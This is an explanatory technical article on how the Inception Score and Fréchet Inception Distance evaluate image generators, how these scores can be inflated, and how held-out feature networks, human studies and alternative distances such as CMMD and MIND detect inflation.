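# Gaming the Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance

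## How the Inception Score and FID use a classifier to judge images

The Inception Score (IS) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) are automatic measures of how well a program generates images. A neural network trained to sort photographs into categories processes the generated images, and a formula turns its output into one number. Researchers use that number to rank generators, to pick the best version of a generator they are working on and, lately, to train generators by optimizing it directly.

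A score can improve while the images stay the same, either by design or as an accident of ordinary research practice. Both happen because of what the network computes and how little of it the two formulas keep.

### Generators, ImageNet and the Inception network

An image generator is a network that turns random numbers into a picture, often guided by a category or sentence that specifies what the picture should show. Both scores first appeared in work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A GAN has a generator, which makes images from noise, and a discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. Training uses the discriminator's results to adjust the generator's weights so that its next images are more likely to pass as real. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in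 which the generator produces the same few pictures repeatedly. Each picture may look convincing, so a score that rated images one at a time would miss the problem.

A diffusion model instead learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up a little at a time. This is slow. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) lists one denoising generator, JiT-L, at 50 steps and 200 passes through the network per image. A one-step generator makes its image in a single pass, as a GAN does, so it takes far less computation to run. It is also easier to train against a score, because the training signal has to travel back through one pass instead of 200.

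The photographs come from ImageNet, a large labelled collection best known for the yearly recognition contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The relevant version has 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, which are real photographs kept out of training. The categories include many breeds of dog, but none for a person or a face.

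The classifier behind both scores is Inception-v3, which Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) presented in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. It takes a picture resized to 299 by 299 pixels and passes it through a long series of layers that shrink the grid while recording more about each position. By the end there is an 8-by-8 grid with 2,048 numbers at every position. The network averages each of the 2,048 over the 64 positions, which discards most of the information about where in the picture anything was. The resulting list of 2,048 numbers is the penultimate layer, and its entries are the image's features. A last layer combines them linearly into 1,000 logits, one raw number $z_k$ for each category $k$, and the softmax function converts these into class probabilities that add up to 1:

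$$p(k \mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

On a single view of each validation photograph, the network's top guess is wrong about 21% of the time.

IS uses the 1,000 probabilities, while FID uses the 2,048 features just before them. FID therefore compares images in a feature space, where each image is a point whose coordinates are the numbers a trained network assigns to it.

### The Inception Score

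Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed IS as an alternative to human annotators, whose answers varied with the set-up of the task and with their motivation. They wanted each image to contain a recognizable object, in which case the classifier should put most of its probability on one category. They also wanted variety, so the images taken together should spread over many categories. The formula combines the two:

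$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the list of class probabilities for one generated image $x$, and $p(y)$ is the average of those lists over all the generated images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one list departs from the other:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two lists of probabilities agree. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ means an average over images, and the exponential only makes the results easier to compare. A high score therefore means that a typical image's label probabilities differ greatly from the average for the set.

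Another way to read the formula comes from Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*. They show that the logarithm of IS is the mutual information between image and label, which splits into two entropies:

$$\ln \mathrm{IS}=H(y)-H(y\mid x)$$

Entropy, $H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, measures uncertainty. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label of an image drawn from the set but not yet seen, and it is large when the set covers many categories evenly. $H(y\mid x)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the classifier has processed the image. IS is the exponential of the difference $H(y)-H(y\mid x)$. With 1,000 categories, $H(y)$ is at most $\ln 1000$ and $H(y\mid x)$ is at least zero, so IS cannot exceed 1,000. Seeing the image cannot, on average, increase the uncertainty about its label, so the difference is never negative and IS cannot fall below 1.

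A classifier with only four categories makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the generated images divide evenly among the categories and each receives a probability of 0.97 for one category and 0.01 for each of the others. The average list is then 0.25 throughout, and the divergence for every image is

$$0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.25}+3\times 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.25}\approx 1.22$$

The score is $e^{1.22}$, or about 3.4 out of a possible 4. If the same classifier returns 0.25 for every category on every image, each list equals the average and the score is 1. Other cases fill in the range:

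| Generated images (four categories) | $H(y)$ | $H(y\mid x)$ | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident labels, all four categories equally common | 1.39 | 0.17 | 3.4 |
| Confident labels, only two categories, equally common | 0.79 | 0.17 | 1.9 |
| Confident labels, one category only | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.0 |
| Uniform probabilities on every image | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.0 |

The Inception Score roughly counts the categories that a generator produces distinctly. A generator gets the minimum score if it makes flawless images of only one kind of object, or if it makes only unrecognizable smears.

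### The Fréchet Inception Distance

IS has no reference point in the real world, and Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to supply one. They run a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception-v3 and keep the 2,048 features of each. For each set they compute the mean of every feature and the covariance of every pair, that is, how strongly the two features rise and fall together. FID compares these summaries:

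$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

The subscripts $r$ and $g$ mark the real and generated sets. The list $\mu$ holds 2,048 means, $\Sigma$ is a 2,048-by-2,048 table of covariances, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. A lower FID is better, and zero means the two sets have the same means and covariances.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on that feature, and the generated ones have mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the first term is 1 and the second is $1+4-2\sqrt{1\times 4}=1$, so the distance is 2. The generated images are off centre and too varied on this feature, and the two faults contribute equally. If their standard deviation were 0, the distance would still be 2, because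 too little variety raises the distance just as too much does.

The formula is the squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Heusel and colleagues use only means and covariances "for practical reasons". They assume a Gaussian because it has the greatest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and so adds the least further structure. The same calculation works on the features of any network, not just Inception, and the general version is called the Fréchet distance (FD).

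### The usual protocol

Heusel and colleagues computed the statistics for real images from the whole training set and those for generated images from 50,000 samples, which is still the convention. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (2026), for instance, compares 50,000 generated images with the full ImageNet training set. It balances its samples by generating exactly 50 images for each of the 1,000 categories. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) instead uses the 50,000 validation images as its reference, so its FIDs are not directly comparable with those computed against the training set.

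Sample size and the copy of Inception used can change FID considerably. Each covariance table has about 2.1 million distinct entries, which small samples estimate badly. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues measured both effects on a StyleGAN2 generator (a type of GAN) that makes portraits. Its FID was 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. Replacing the TensorFlow copy of Inception-v3 with the PyTorch copy, which has different weights, then lowered the same generator's FID from 5.30 to 3.69. They warn that differences this large could be mistaken for state-of-the-art performance. IS also varies with the network used. Barratt and Sharma scored one fixed set of 50,000 real photographs with three versions of Inception, all of similar accuracy, and got results from 9.7 to 11.2.

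On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues report that the real validation images have an FID of 1.68 and an IS of 232.2. The FID is not zero because the validation photographs are a different sample from the training photographs. JiT-L, run with its full 50 steps, gets an FID of 2.59 and an IS of 288.5. When the researchers forced it to produce an image in a single step, which it had never learned to do, the pictures made no sense, and both scores reflected this, with the FID rising to 291.59 and the IS falling to 2.0.

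### The original evidence for the scores

In 2016, Salimans and colleagues supported IS with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten categories. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, an even mix of real images and images from their best GAN, and asked which were real. The workers were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the experiment used only the top 1% of generated images by IS, accuracy dropped to 71.4%, so images that scored well were somewhat harder to tell from photographs.

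This is a modest effect, and the human judgements were themselves inconsistent. The researchers could sort the same images with more than 95% accuracy, and annotators who received feedback on their mistakes became much better at spotting flaws. As further evidence, the researchers compared versions of their own model, each with one technique removed. The IS ranking matched their opinion of the samples, partly collapsed versions scored low, and real images scored highest. They describe the correlation with human judgement as high but give no coefficient.

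*Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2017) lists Inception Scores on CIFAR-10 of 8.09 for the 2016 model and 11.24 for real data. On ImageNet, many generators now score higher than real photographs, at around 300 compared with 232.2 in the comparison by Yang and colleagues. People in the same study still preferred the real photographs to the output of every generator tested.

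Salimans and colleagues recommended their score as a rough guide for models "trained via some independent criterion", and warned that "directly optimizing Inception score will lead to the generation of adversarial examples". An adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier confidently gives an answer that nothing visible in the image justifies. They had observed the correlation with human judgement among generators trained without IS, so it might not hold for generators tuned to the score. Barratt and Sharma later confirmed the warning by producing altered images with a nearly perfect IS.

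Heusel and colleagues supported FID in another way, by damaging real images. They took 50,000 pictures from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and degraded them in steps, with the statistics of the whole undamaged dataset as the reference. There were six kinds of damage:

- random noise, making up to 75% of the picture
- blur
- five black rectangles at random positions
- a whirlpool-like swirl
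- pixels flipped to black or white, up to 30% of them
- replacement of up to 75% of the faces with ImageNet photographs

FID rose with each increase in every kind of damage to the images. For comparison, IS was converted into a distance by subtracting it from its maximum. This distance fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell as the damage increased.

That is good evidence that FID responds to visible degradation, and it explains much of why FID displaced IS as the main metric. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that FID agrees with human judgment. The experiment had no human raters and relied on the reasonable assumption that more blur looks worse, though the paper also shows sample GAN faces at FIDs between 500 and 3 so readers can judge for themselves. The distortions were also much coarser than the differences between the generators that researchers now rank by FID.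 Even the mildest level of noise replaced a quarter of the picture's content.

The choice of faces also put IS at a disadvantage. Barratt and Sharma argue that IS makes sense only when the classifier and the generator were trained on the same dataset, and Inception-v3 has no category for faces. The last kind of damage, mixing ImageNet photographs into a set of portraits, even helps raise the score because it adds varied, easily labelled objects, which IS rewards.

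### What the formulas leave out

The IS formula does not use real images. A generator can therefore earn a high score without producing output that resembles the real data, and in some cases the highest score requires output that differs from it. Barratt and Sharma give a one-dimensional example in which the real data come from two overlapping bell curves, centred at −1 and 1, and an ideal classifier estimates which curve a number came from. The generator with the best score produces only numbers infinitely far out on either side, where the classifier's estimate is certain. The real data score lower because many values lie in the overlap, where the estimate is uncertain.

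IS also doesn't measure variety within a category. In the four-category example, a generator that produced only four pictures, one for each category, would still get 3.4. Zhou and colleagues make this point and add that IS treats real photographs unevenly. Among CIFAR-10's training images, the Inception network's labels have an average entropy of 2.14 for trucks and 3.80 for birds, so real birds count as less clear pictures than real trucks on average. Barratt and Sharma note that a generator that had memorized a suitable part of the training set would score extremely well on IS. Copying the training images would also give a good FID, because the copies have the same statistics as the originals.

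FID does use real images, but it reduces each set of images to means and covariances, which different distributions can share. For example, a feature that takes only the values −1 and 1, equally often, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as does a standard normal distribution. The Fréchet distance between the two is therefore zero, even though the feature never takes a value near 0. FID also combines two faults, unrealistic images and missing variety, into one number, so readers can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

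The features also limit what the FID can detect. Inception-v3 learned them by training to classify ImageNet images, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues point out that such a network need not encode image properties that don't help with classification. Only one linear layer separates the features from the logits, so the features are closely tied to the ImageNet classes. If mismatched eyes in a portrait don't change its 2,048 averages, they don't affect the FID.

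## How to tell a real gain from an inflated score

Inflation is an improvement in a score that neither human judges nor independent feature spaces confirm. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, produced an extreme case. Starting from 512 small images of random noise, Chen adjusted the pixels until the means and covariances of their Inception features came close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still look like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs. (Both numbers are high because 512 images are far too few for a good estimate.)

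Few cases are this obvious. FID can also change by chance, because of how it is estimated, or because the generator copies its training images. It can even get worse while the generator improves.

### Other explanations for a change in score

Two random draws from the same generator give slightly different scores. This sampling noise can raise or lower a score, and scoring several draws shows how large it is. A permutation test checks whether the gap between generated and real images could be due to chance. It pools the two sets, shuffles the labels many times, and counts how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the original ones. Chen ran one with a distance designed for the purpose. The fresh photographs were no further from the reference set than chance would explain (p = 0.328). For the noise images, none of the 499 shuffles gave a distance as large as the actual one.

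Small samples bias FID upward. Chen measured an FID of 24.3 between two sets of 2,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs and 1.99 between sets of 25,000. A team that switched to a larger sample would therefore see its FID fall for the same model. Its Fréchet distance in any other feature space would fall too, so checking with a second network would seem to confirm the gain. Other comparisons mean little unless the sample sizes match.

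Even at a fixed sample size, the bias differs between generators, a finding that *TRIG* (2026) attributes to Chong and Forsyth (2020). In practice the differences can be small. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, computed Fréchet distances for eleven ImageNet generators at sample sizes from 5,000 to 50,000 and extrapolated to an infinite sample. In their preferred feature space, the distances ranged from 79 to 401, and the extrapolation lowered them by 7.8 to 9.3 without changing the ranking.

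Neither check for inflation catches a generator that has memorized its training set, because people will take the copies for photographs and the copies will lie near the training data in any feature space. To look for copies directly, Stein and colleagues found the nearest training image to each generated picture by pixel distance, then divided that distance by the average distance between the training image and its own nearest neighbours. A very low ratio marks a copy, though researchers have to tune the threshold by hand. Most of the CIFAR-10 generators had produced exact copies, but the team found no conclusive case on ImageNet. Some images from one ImageNet diffusion model, DiT-XL-2, closely imitated particular training photographs, but they made up less than 0.5% of its output. The team also tried three automatic memorization scores and found none reliable. Two of them hardly changed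 when the team replaced the training set with test images that the generators had never seen.

FID can also miss a real gain. On ImageNet, the diffusion model LDM has a worse FID than the GAN StyleGAN-XL, 4.29 compared with 2.91. But people trying to tell generated images from photographs made mistakes 31% of the time with LDM and 15% of the time with StyleGAN-XL.

### Human comparison

Those error rates come from the same study by Stein and colleagues, the largest of its kind when it appeared. In total, 1,036 people gave more than 207,000 answers about 41 generators, each trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ (faces) or LSUN (bedrooms). At least 25 people judged each generator. They saw one image at a time, with no time limit, and decided whether it was real or generated. They knew that half the images were real. They practised on 40 images and then judged 200 more, learning the right answer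 after each one. If nobody could tell a generator's images from its training images, its error rate would be 50%.

Mistaking a real photograph for a fake also counts as an error, and people did this more often when the generator was better. They took 15.5% of real ImageNet photographs for fakes when the fakes came from BigGAN, an older GAN, and 32.9% when the fakes came from the most convincing diffusion model. Both groups saw real photographs from the same pool of 2,000.

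The table compares the answers with the scores for six of the eleven ImageNet generators. The last column is the Fréchet distance (FD) in the feature space of DINOv2, the network the researchers recommended.

| Generator | Type | Human error rate | FID | FD with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL-2, strong guidance | Diffusion | 33.0% | 17.24 | 99.2 |
| LDM | Diffusion | 30.9% | 4.29 | 112.4 |
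| DiT-XL-2 | Diffusion | 28.6% | 2.80 | 79.4 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 21.2% | 4.16 | 228.4 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 15.8% | 7.94 | 401.2 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 15.3% | 2.91 | 214.9 |

StyleGAN-XL had the second-best FID of the eleven generators but fooled people least often. Diffusion models as a group fooled people significantly more often than any other type of generator on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms, and tied with GANs on faces. Stein and colleagues conclude that Inception's features unfairly penalize diffusion models.

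FID also penalizes missing variety, which a person looking at single images cannot see, so the researchers checked whether that explained the disagreement. It does explain the top row, because strong guidance makes each picture more typical of its category but reduces variety. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct images, fell from 14.2 to 5.6 for 100 images in a category. But GigaGAN was less varied than most of the diffusion models and still had a better FID than all of them except the standard DiT-XL-2. On ImageNet, the rarity of a real photograph had no correlation with how often people called it fake, so they were not rejecting photographs for being unusual.

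Readers can check the case for DINOv2 by using the study's published tables to compute the rank correlation between a score and the human error rate. The correlation is 1 when the score orders the generators exactly as people did, and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

| Dataset | Generators | FID | FD with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 8 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
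| Faces | 9 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Excluding the strongly guided DiT improves FID's correlation on ImageNet, but only to 0.14. DINOv2 does far better than Inception on ImageNet and bedrooms, but by this measure it has no advantage on faces.

### Held-out feature spaces

Human studies are too slow and expensive to repeat for every version of a generator. A cheaper check is to recompute the Fréchet distance using features from a network that played no part in training, selecting or tuning the generator. If a change lowers FID by exploiting a peculiarity of Inception, the distance in the other network's features should stay the same or get worse.

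How much this proves depends on how far the second network differs from Inception. The usual alternatives learned without ImageNet's labels.

| Network | What it learned to do | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| SwAV | Put different views of an image in the same cluster | ImageNet |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches of an image | ImageNet |
| CLIP | Match images with their captions | Captioned images, mostly from the web |
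| DINOv2 | Predict the features of one view of an image from another view | 142 million images from common datasets and the web |

Of the four networks, SwAV is the least independent of Inception. It learned from the same photographs and is also a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. Stein and colleagues made heatmaps of the image regions that most affected each Fréchet distance. SwAV's heatmaps overlapped with those of ordinary classifiers more than the heatmaps of any other label-free network did. Fréchet distances computed with SwAV also matched people's answers poorly. ConvNeXt, a larger and newer classifier, had the same narrow focus as Inception despite training on far more categories.

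MAE was also trained only on ImageNet photographs, but filling in missing patches depends more on texture and shape than on the identity of an object. CLIP's training data, by contrast, differ greatly from Inception's. Its original version was trained on 400 million captioned images, according to *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025). But captions mostly name the main objects in a picture, and CLIP's features concentrate on those objects, somewhat as a classifier's do. DINOv2's heatmaps covered the structure of the whole image as well as its main objects, which was another reason for the recommendation.

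Whether a feature network gives an independent check also depends on the generator. SeFi-Image generates its images in a space built on DINOv2 features, so DINOv2 is not an independent check on it. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tested a method that draws on retrieved photographs and found that it had the best DINOv2 distance in all nine settings. The method also had the best CLIP-based distance in eight of them. In the ninth, which used SeFi-Image, its CLIP-based distance was 0.602, compared with 0.559 for the generator's standard sampler (lower is better).

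Distances from different networks are on different scales, so they cannot simply be averaged. Yang and colleagues solve this by dividing each one by the distance for real validation images in the same feature space. For a network $\phi$, generated images $G$, training images $T$ and validation images $V$, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi(G)=\frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(G,T)}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(V,T)}$$

Their summary score, FDr6, is the average of this ratio over six networks:

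$$\mathrm{FDr}^6(G)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\mathrm{FDr}_{\phi_i}(G)$$

The six are Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP, the last two trained on both images and text. Validation images score 1.0 by definition. A ratio below 1.0 means that generated images score better than real photographs, as many now do on FID.

The one-step generator pMF-B has an FID of 3.31, and the validation images have 1.68, so its Inception ratio is about 1.98. Its ratios in the other spaces are 1.93 for ConvNeXt, 10.13 for DINOv2, 13.81 for MAE, 31.03 for SigLIP and 23.30 for CLIP. The average is

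$$\frac{1.98+1.93+10.13+13.81+31.03+23.30}{6}\approx 13.70$$

This generator is about twice as far from the training set as real photographs are when measured by FID, and 23 times as far when measured by CLIP. The six networks do not carry equal weight in this example, since SigLIP and CLIP, which were trained in similar ways, contribute about two-thirds of the total. FDr6 is a fully held-out measure only if the generator's developers used none of the six networks, so Yang and colleagues list CLIP separately in experiments that train on some of the others. They recommend FDr6 as a more robust automatic measure than FID but say that it does not replace human evaluation.

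### Changing the distance as well

FDr6 still reduces each set of images to means and covariances, a weakness that a better network doesn't remove. Chen could also construct sets of features that scored better than real photographs in the feature space of DINO, DINOv2's predecessor.

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, replaced both the features and the formula. Their measure, CMMD, takes CLIP features and compares the two sets by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

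$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),\qquad k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

$x$ and $x'$ are the features of two real images, and $y$ and $y'$ are the features of two generated ones. The function $k$ measures similarity, and is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The formula compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel. Otherwise, a positive remainder is left. The estimate is unbiased, so a small sample does not raise or lower it on average.

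The *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024) tests the Fréchet distance on two arrangements of points in a plane. One is a single round Gaussian cloud, and the other is four smaller clouds centred along the axes at equal distances $\lambda$ from the middle. If the variance of each small cloud is $\lambda^2/2$ less than that of the large one, the two arrangements have the same mean and covariance. Their Fréchet distance is then zero, as *FLD+* (2024) also points out, whereas their MMD is above zero. According to *M3-Score* (2026), CMMD's developers showed that on images FID could contradict human raters, miss gradual improvements and even improve when the pictures were distorted, while CMMD behaved consistently. *M3-Score*, which is about radiology images, adds that CLIP learned from ordinary photographs, so these results may not carry over to medical scans.

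Attempts to game CMMD are hard to find, so its resistance to gaming is largely untested. Some evidence about CMMD's formula comes from a newer measure's developers.

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, kept Inception for their experiments and changed the distance, though their formula works with any network. The Monge Inception Distance (MIND) picks a random direction $u$ in the feature space and projects every image onto it, so that each image becomes one number. It then sorts the real and generated numbers separately, pairs them off in order and averages the squared differences. With $n$ images in each set, $M$ directions and $d$ features, the result is

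$$\mathrm{MIND}=\frac{3d}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\mathrm{sort}(u_i^{\top}X)_j-\mathrm{sort}(u_i^{\top}Y)_j\big)^2$$

The factor $3d$ only brings the values close to those of FID. Suppose four real images fall at −1, −1, 1 and 1 along one direction, and four generated ones fall at −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero. But when the two sets are paired in sorted order, the pairs differ by 0.41, 1, 1 and 0.41, and the average squared difference is about 0.59.

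Berthet and colleagues tested MIND on 64-pixel ImageNet images. It reliably distinguished a diffusion model's output from real photographs with 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000. It was also better than FID at ranking slight blurring, faint rectangles and small proportions of added celebrity faces by severity, though MMD did equally well with 5,000 images or more. None of these tests involved human raters. MIND also tracks FID closely during training, which makes it a good substitute that takes fewer resources but provides little evidence about whether it corrects Inception's errors.

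The team then tried to game its own measure. They started with 4,096 copies of one image and computed a target point in feature space for each, so that the targets' weighted mean and covariance matched the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of real features. For each principal direction $u_i$ of the real features, two targets lie at $\mu\pm\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}\,u_i$, with weights proportional to the variance in that direction. They adjusted each copy's pixels to move its features toward its target. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value, MMD to 12.2% and MIND to 31.1%, although the images still looked like copies of the original.

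MIND was the most resistant, but its value still fell by more than two-thirds under an attack that targeted means and covariances. An attack aimed directly at MIND would presumably lower it further. The MMD result applies only partly to CMMD, because this experiment used Inception features instead of CLIP features.

In Chen's independent tests with 200 feature vectors in each set, MIND usually detected a shift in the average, but it detected a 5% loss of spread in only 18% of trials. FID detected that loss in at most 8%. These samples were much smaller than the 5,000 that MIND's developers recommend.

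For ordinary generators, the choice of network seems to matter more than the choice of formula. Stein and colleagues found that the Fréchet distance and a version of MMD ranked generators almost identically when both used the same feature space. The formula becomes important when someone has deliberately matched the means and covariances.

### A second network is still a proxy

Held-out networks are also stand-ins for human judgement, and they may miss the same flaws as Inception. The risk is greatest with other ImageNet classifiers. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that a false gain in FID partly persisted when they measured it with ResNet-50. Some risk remains with DINOv2. Stein and colleagues recommended it after comparing nine networks on the same 41 generators, so some of its advantage may be specific to those generators. They also chose among versions of the networks by how well their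 features classify ImageNet, which favours features somewhat like Inception's. And the strongly guided DiT ranked second of eleven when scored with DINOv2, despite its severe loss of variety.

However, a held-out network can expose inflation even if it ranks generators poorly, as long as it lacks the particular weakness that produced the gain. A change tailored to Inception is unlikely to improve the distances measured with several dissimilar networks by the same proportion, so a large FID gain that appears with no other network is good evidence of inflation. Agreement between networks is weaker evidence of a real gain, especially if they were trained on the same photographs.

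People can settle some of these cases because their judgement of realism does not depend on any network's features, but they cannot judge variety or detect copying when they see one image at a time. Their answers also depend on the task. Participants in the 2023 study tried to pick out fakes and learned from their mistakes, whereas Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two images they preferred.

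Human studies can also miss small differences. With about 25 people per generator, the ImageNet error rates had standard errors of around 1.5 percentage points, so two generators had to differ by roughly 4 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Researchers often report FID improvements of a few tenths. If a study of this size finds no difference between two generators whose FIDs are that close, the gain may be inflated, or it may be real but too small to detect.

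## Altering images until the Inception Score is nearly perfect

In 2018 Barratt and Sharma altered random noise until its IS came within 14 points of the maximum of 1,000. They used a one-dimensional example, with single numbers in place of images, to explain why real data do not get the highest scores.

### Why real data do not score best

Half of the real numbers in the example come from a bell curve centred at −1 (class A), and half from one centred at 1 (class B). Both curves have a variance of 2, so they overlap a great deal. The ideal classifier compares the heights of the two curves at a number $x$, which gives the probability that $x$ belongs to class B:

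$$p(B\mid x)=\frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/4}}{e^{-(x-1)^2/4}+e^{-(x+1)^2/4}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This probability is 0.5 at $x=0$, 0.73 at $x=1$ and 0.99995 at $x=10$, so a number's class is more certain the further the number is from zero.

Suppose a generator produces only $x$ and $-x$, equally often. The two classes are then equally common, so $H(y)$, the uncertainty about the label before seeing the number, is at its maximum of $\ln 2$. The score becomes $2e^{-H(y\mid x)}$, which depends only on the uncertainty that remains after seeing the number. The same formula applies to any distribution symmetric around zero.

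| Numbers produced | $H(y\mid x)$ | IS |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.582 | 1.12 |
| The real data | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| A single bell curve centred at 0, variance 20 | 0.27 | 1.53 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.191 | 1.65 |
| Anything from −100 to 100, equally likely | 0.016 | 1.97 |
| Minus and plus infinity | 0 | 2 |

The real data score only 1.22 because 42% of the real numbers lie between −1 and 1, where the classifier assigns no class a probability above 73%. A generator that reproduced the real data perfectly would also score 1.22, and it could raise its score by moving its numbers away from zero.

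A Fréchet distance computed on the numbers themselves would penalize the extreme cases. The real data have a standard deviation of 1.73, so a generator that produced only −10 and 10 would have a distance of $(10-1.73)^2$, or about 68. But one that produced only −1.73 and 1.73 would have a distance of zero and an IS of 1.31, still higher than the real data's.

### Adversarial examples

An image can be changed to make a classifier more certain without the change being visible. Training a classifier means computing how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusting the weights to reduce it. To make such an image, called an adversarial example, an attacker keeps the weights fixed, uses the same calculation to find how each pixel value affects the probability of a chosen category, and adjusts the pixels to raise that probability.

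Tiny changes are enough because there are so many pixels. An image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours has 268,203 values. If $g_i$ is the effect of value $i$ on a category's logit, then moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the helpful direction raises the logit by approximately

$$\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

For instance, if the $g_i$ had an average size of 0.01, a step of 0.001 per value would add about 2.7 to the logit. This would make the category about 15 times more probable relative to any category whose logit stayed the same.

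Newer classifiers still have this weakness. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports attacks on eleven networks. On NIQE, which measures how far an image departs from the statistics of natural images, the altered images scored between 4.90 and 5.74, and the unaltered ones scored 5.64.

### Scores of 986 and 900

Barratt and Sharma turned this kind of attack into an image generator. Their procedure starts from a random image $x$, picks a category $j$ and repeats one small step:

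$$x\leftarrow x+0.001\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,p(y=j\mid x)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ lists the effect of every pixel value on the category's probability, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each effect. After 100 steps the procedure outputs the image and moves on to the next category. After all 1,000 categories, it starts again.

This meets both conditions for a perfect score. The labels are spread evenly, so $H(y)$ is close to $\ln 1000$, and each label is almost certain, so $H(y\mid x)$ is close to zero. Starting from uniform random noise, the procedure reached an IS of 986.10, so the classifier's average uncertainty about a label was at most $\ln(1000/986.10)$, or 0.014 nats. On real photographs from the ImageNet validation set, Barratt and Sharma measured 1.97 bits (1.37 nats), about a hundred times as much. No pixel value had moved by more than 0.1 in total,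 a tenth of the range if values run from 0 to 1.

Barratt and Sharma then altered the output of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 and reached an IS of about 900 (the paper prints both 900.15 and 900.10). The published CIFAR-10 generators that Zhou and colleagues list from that period scored between 7.72 and 8.91. Since IS roughly counts distinct categories, a score of 900 implies about 900 kinds of object, but the GAN had learned only ten. According to Barratt and Sharma, the altered images looked no more like natural images than the GAN's original output. They did not test this with human raters, but the improvement implied by the score is so large that refuting it hardly requires a careful study.

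The procedure needs the classifier's gradient for every image it makes, but a generator can also learn during training to produce images that inflate the score. *Score-Guided Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) warns that optimizing IS directly can lead a GAN to produce noise with a high score. Researchers have trained one generator to an IS of 660.

### Scores from different pipelines

IS depends on the network that computes it, even for unaltered images. Barratt and Sharma tested three Inception networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs as well as the 50,000 from CIFAR-10.

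| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | IS of CIFAR-10 photographs | IS of ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v2, TensorFlow | 75.6% | 11.2 | 63.0 |
| Inception-v3, PyTorch | 77.2% | 9.7 | 63.7 |
| Inception-v3, Keras | 77.7% | 10.9 | 65.9 |

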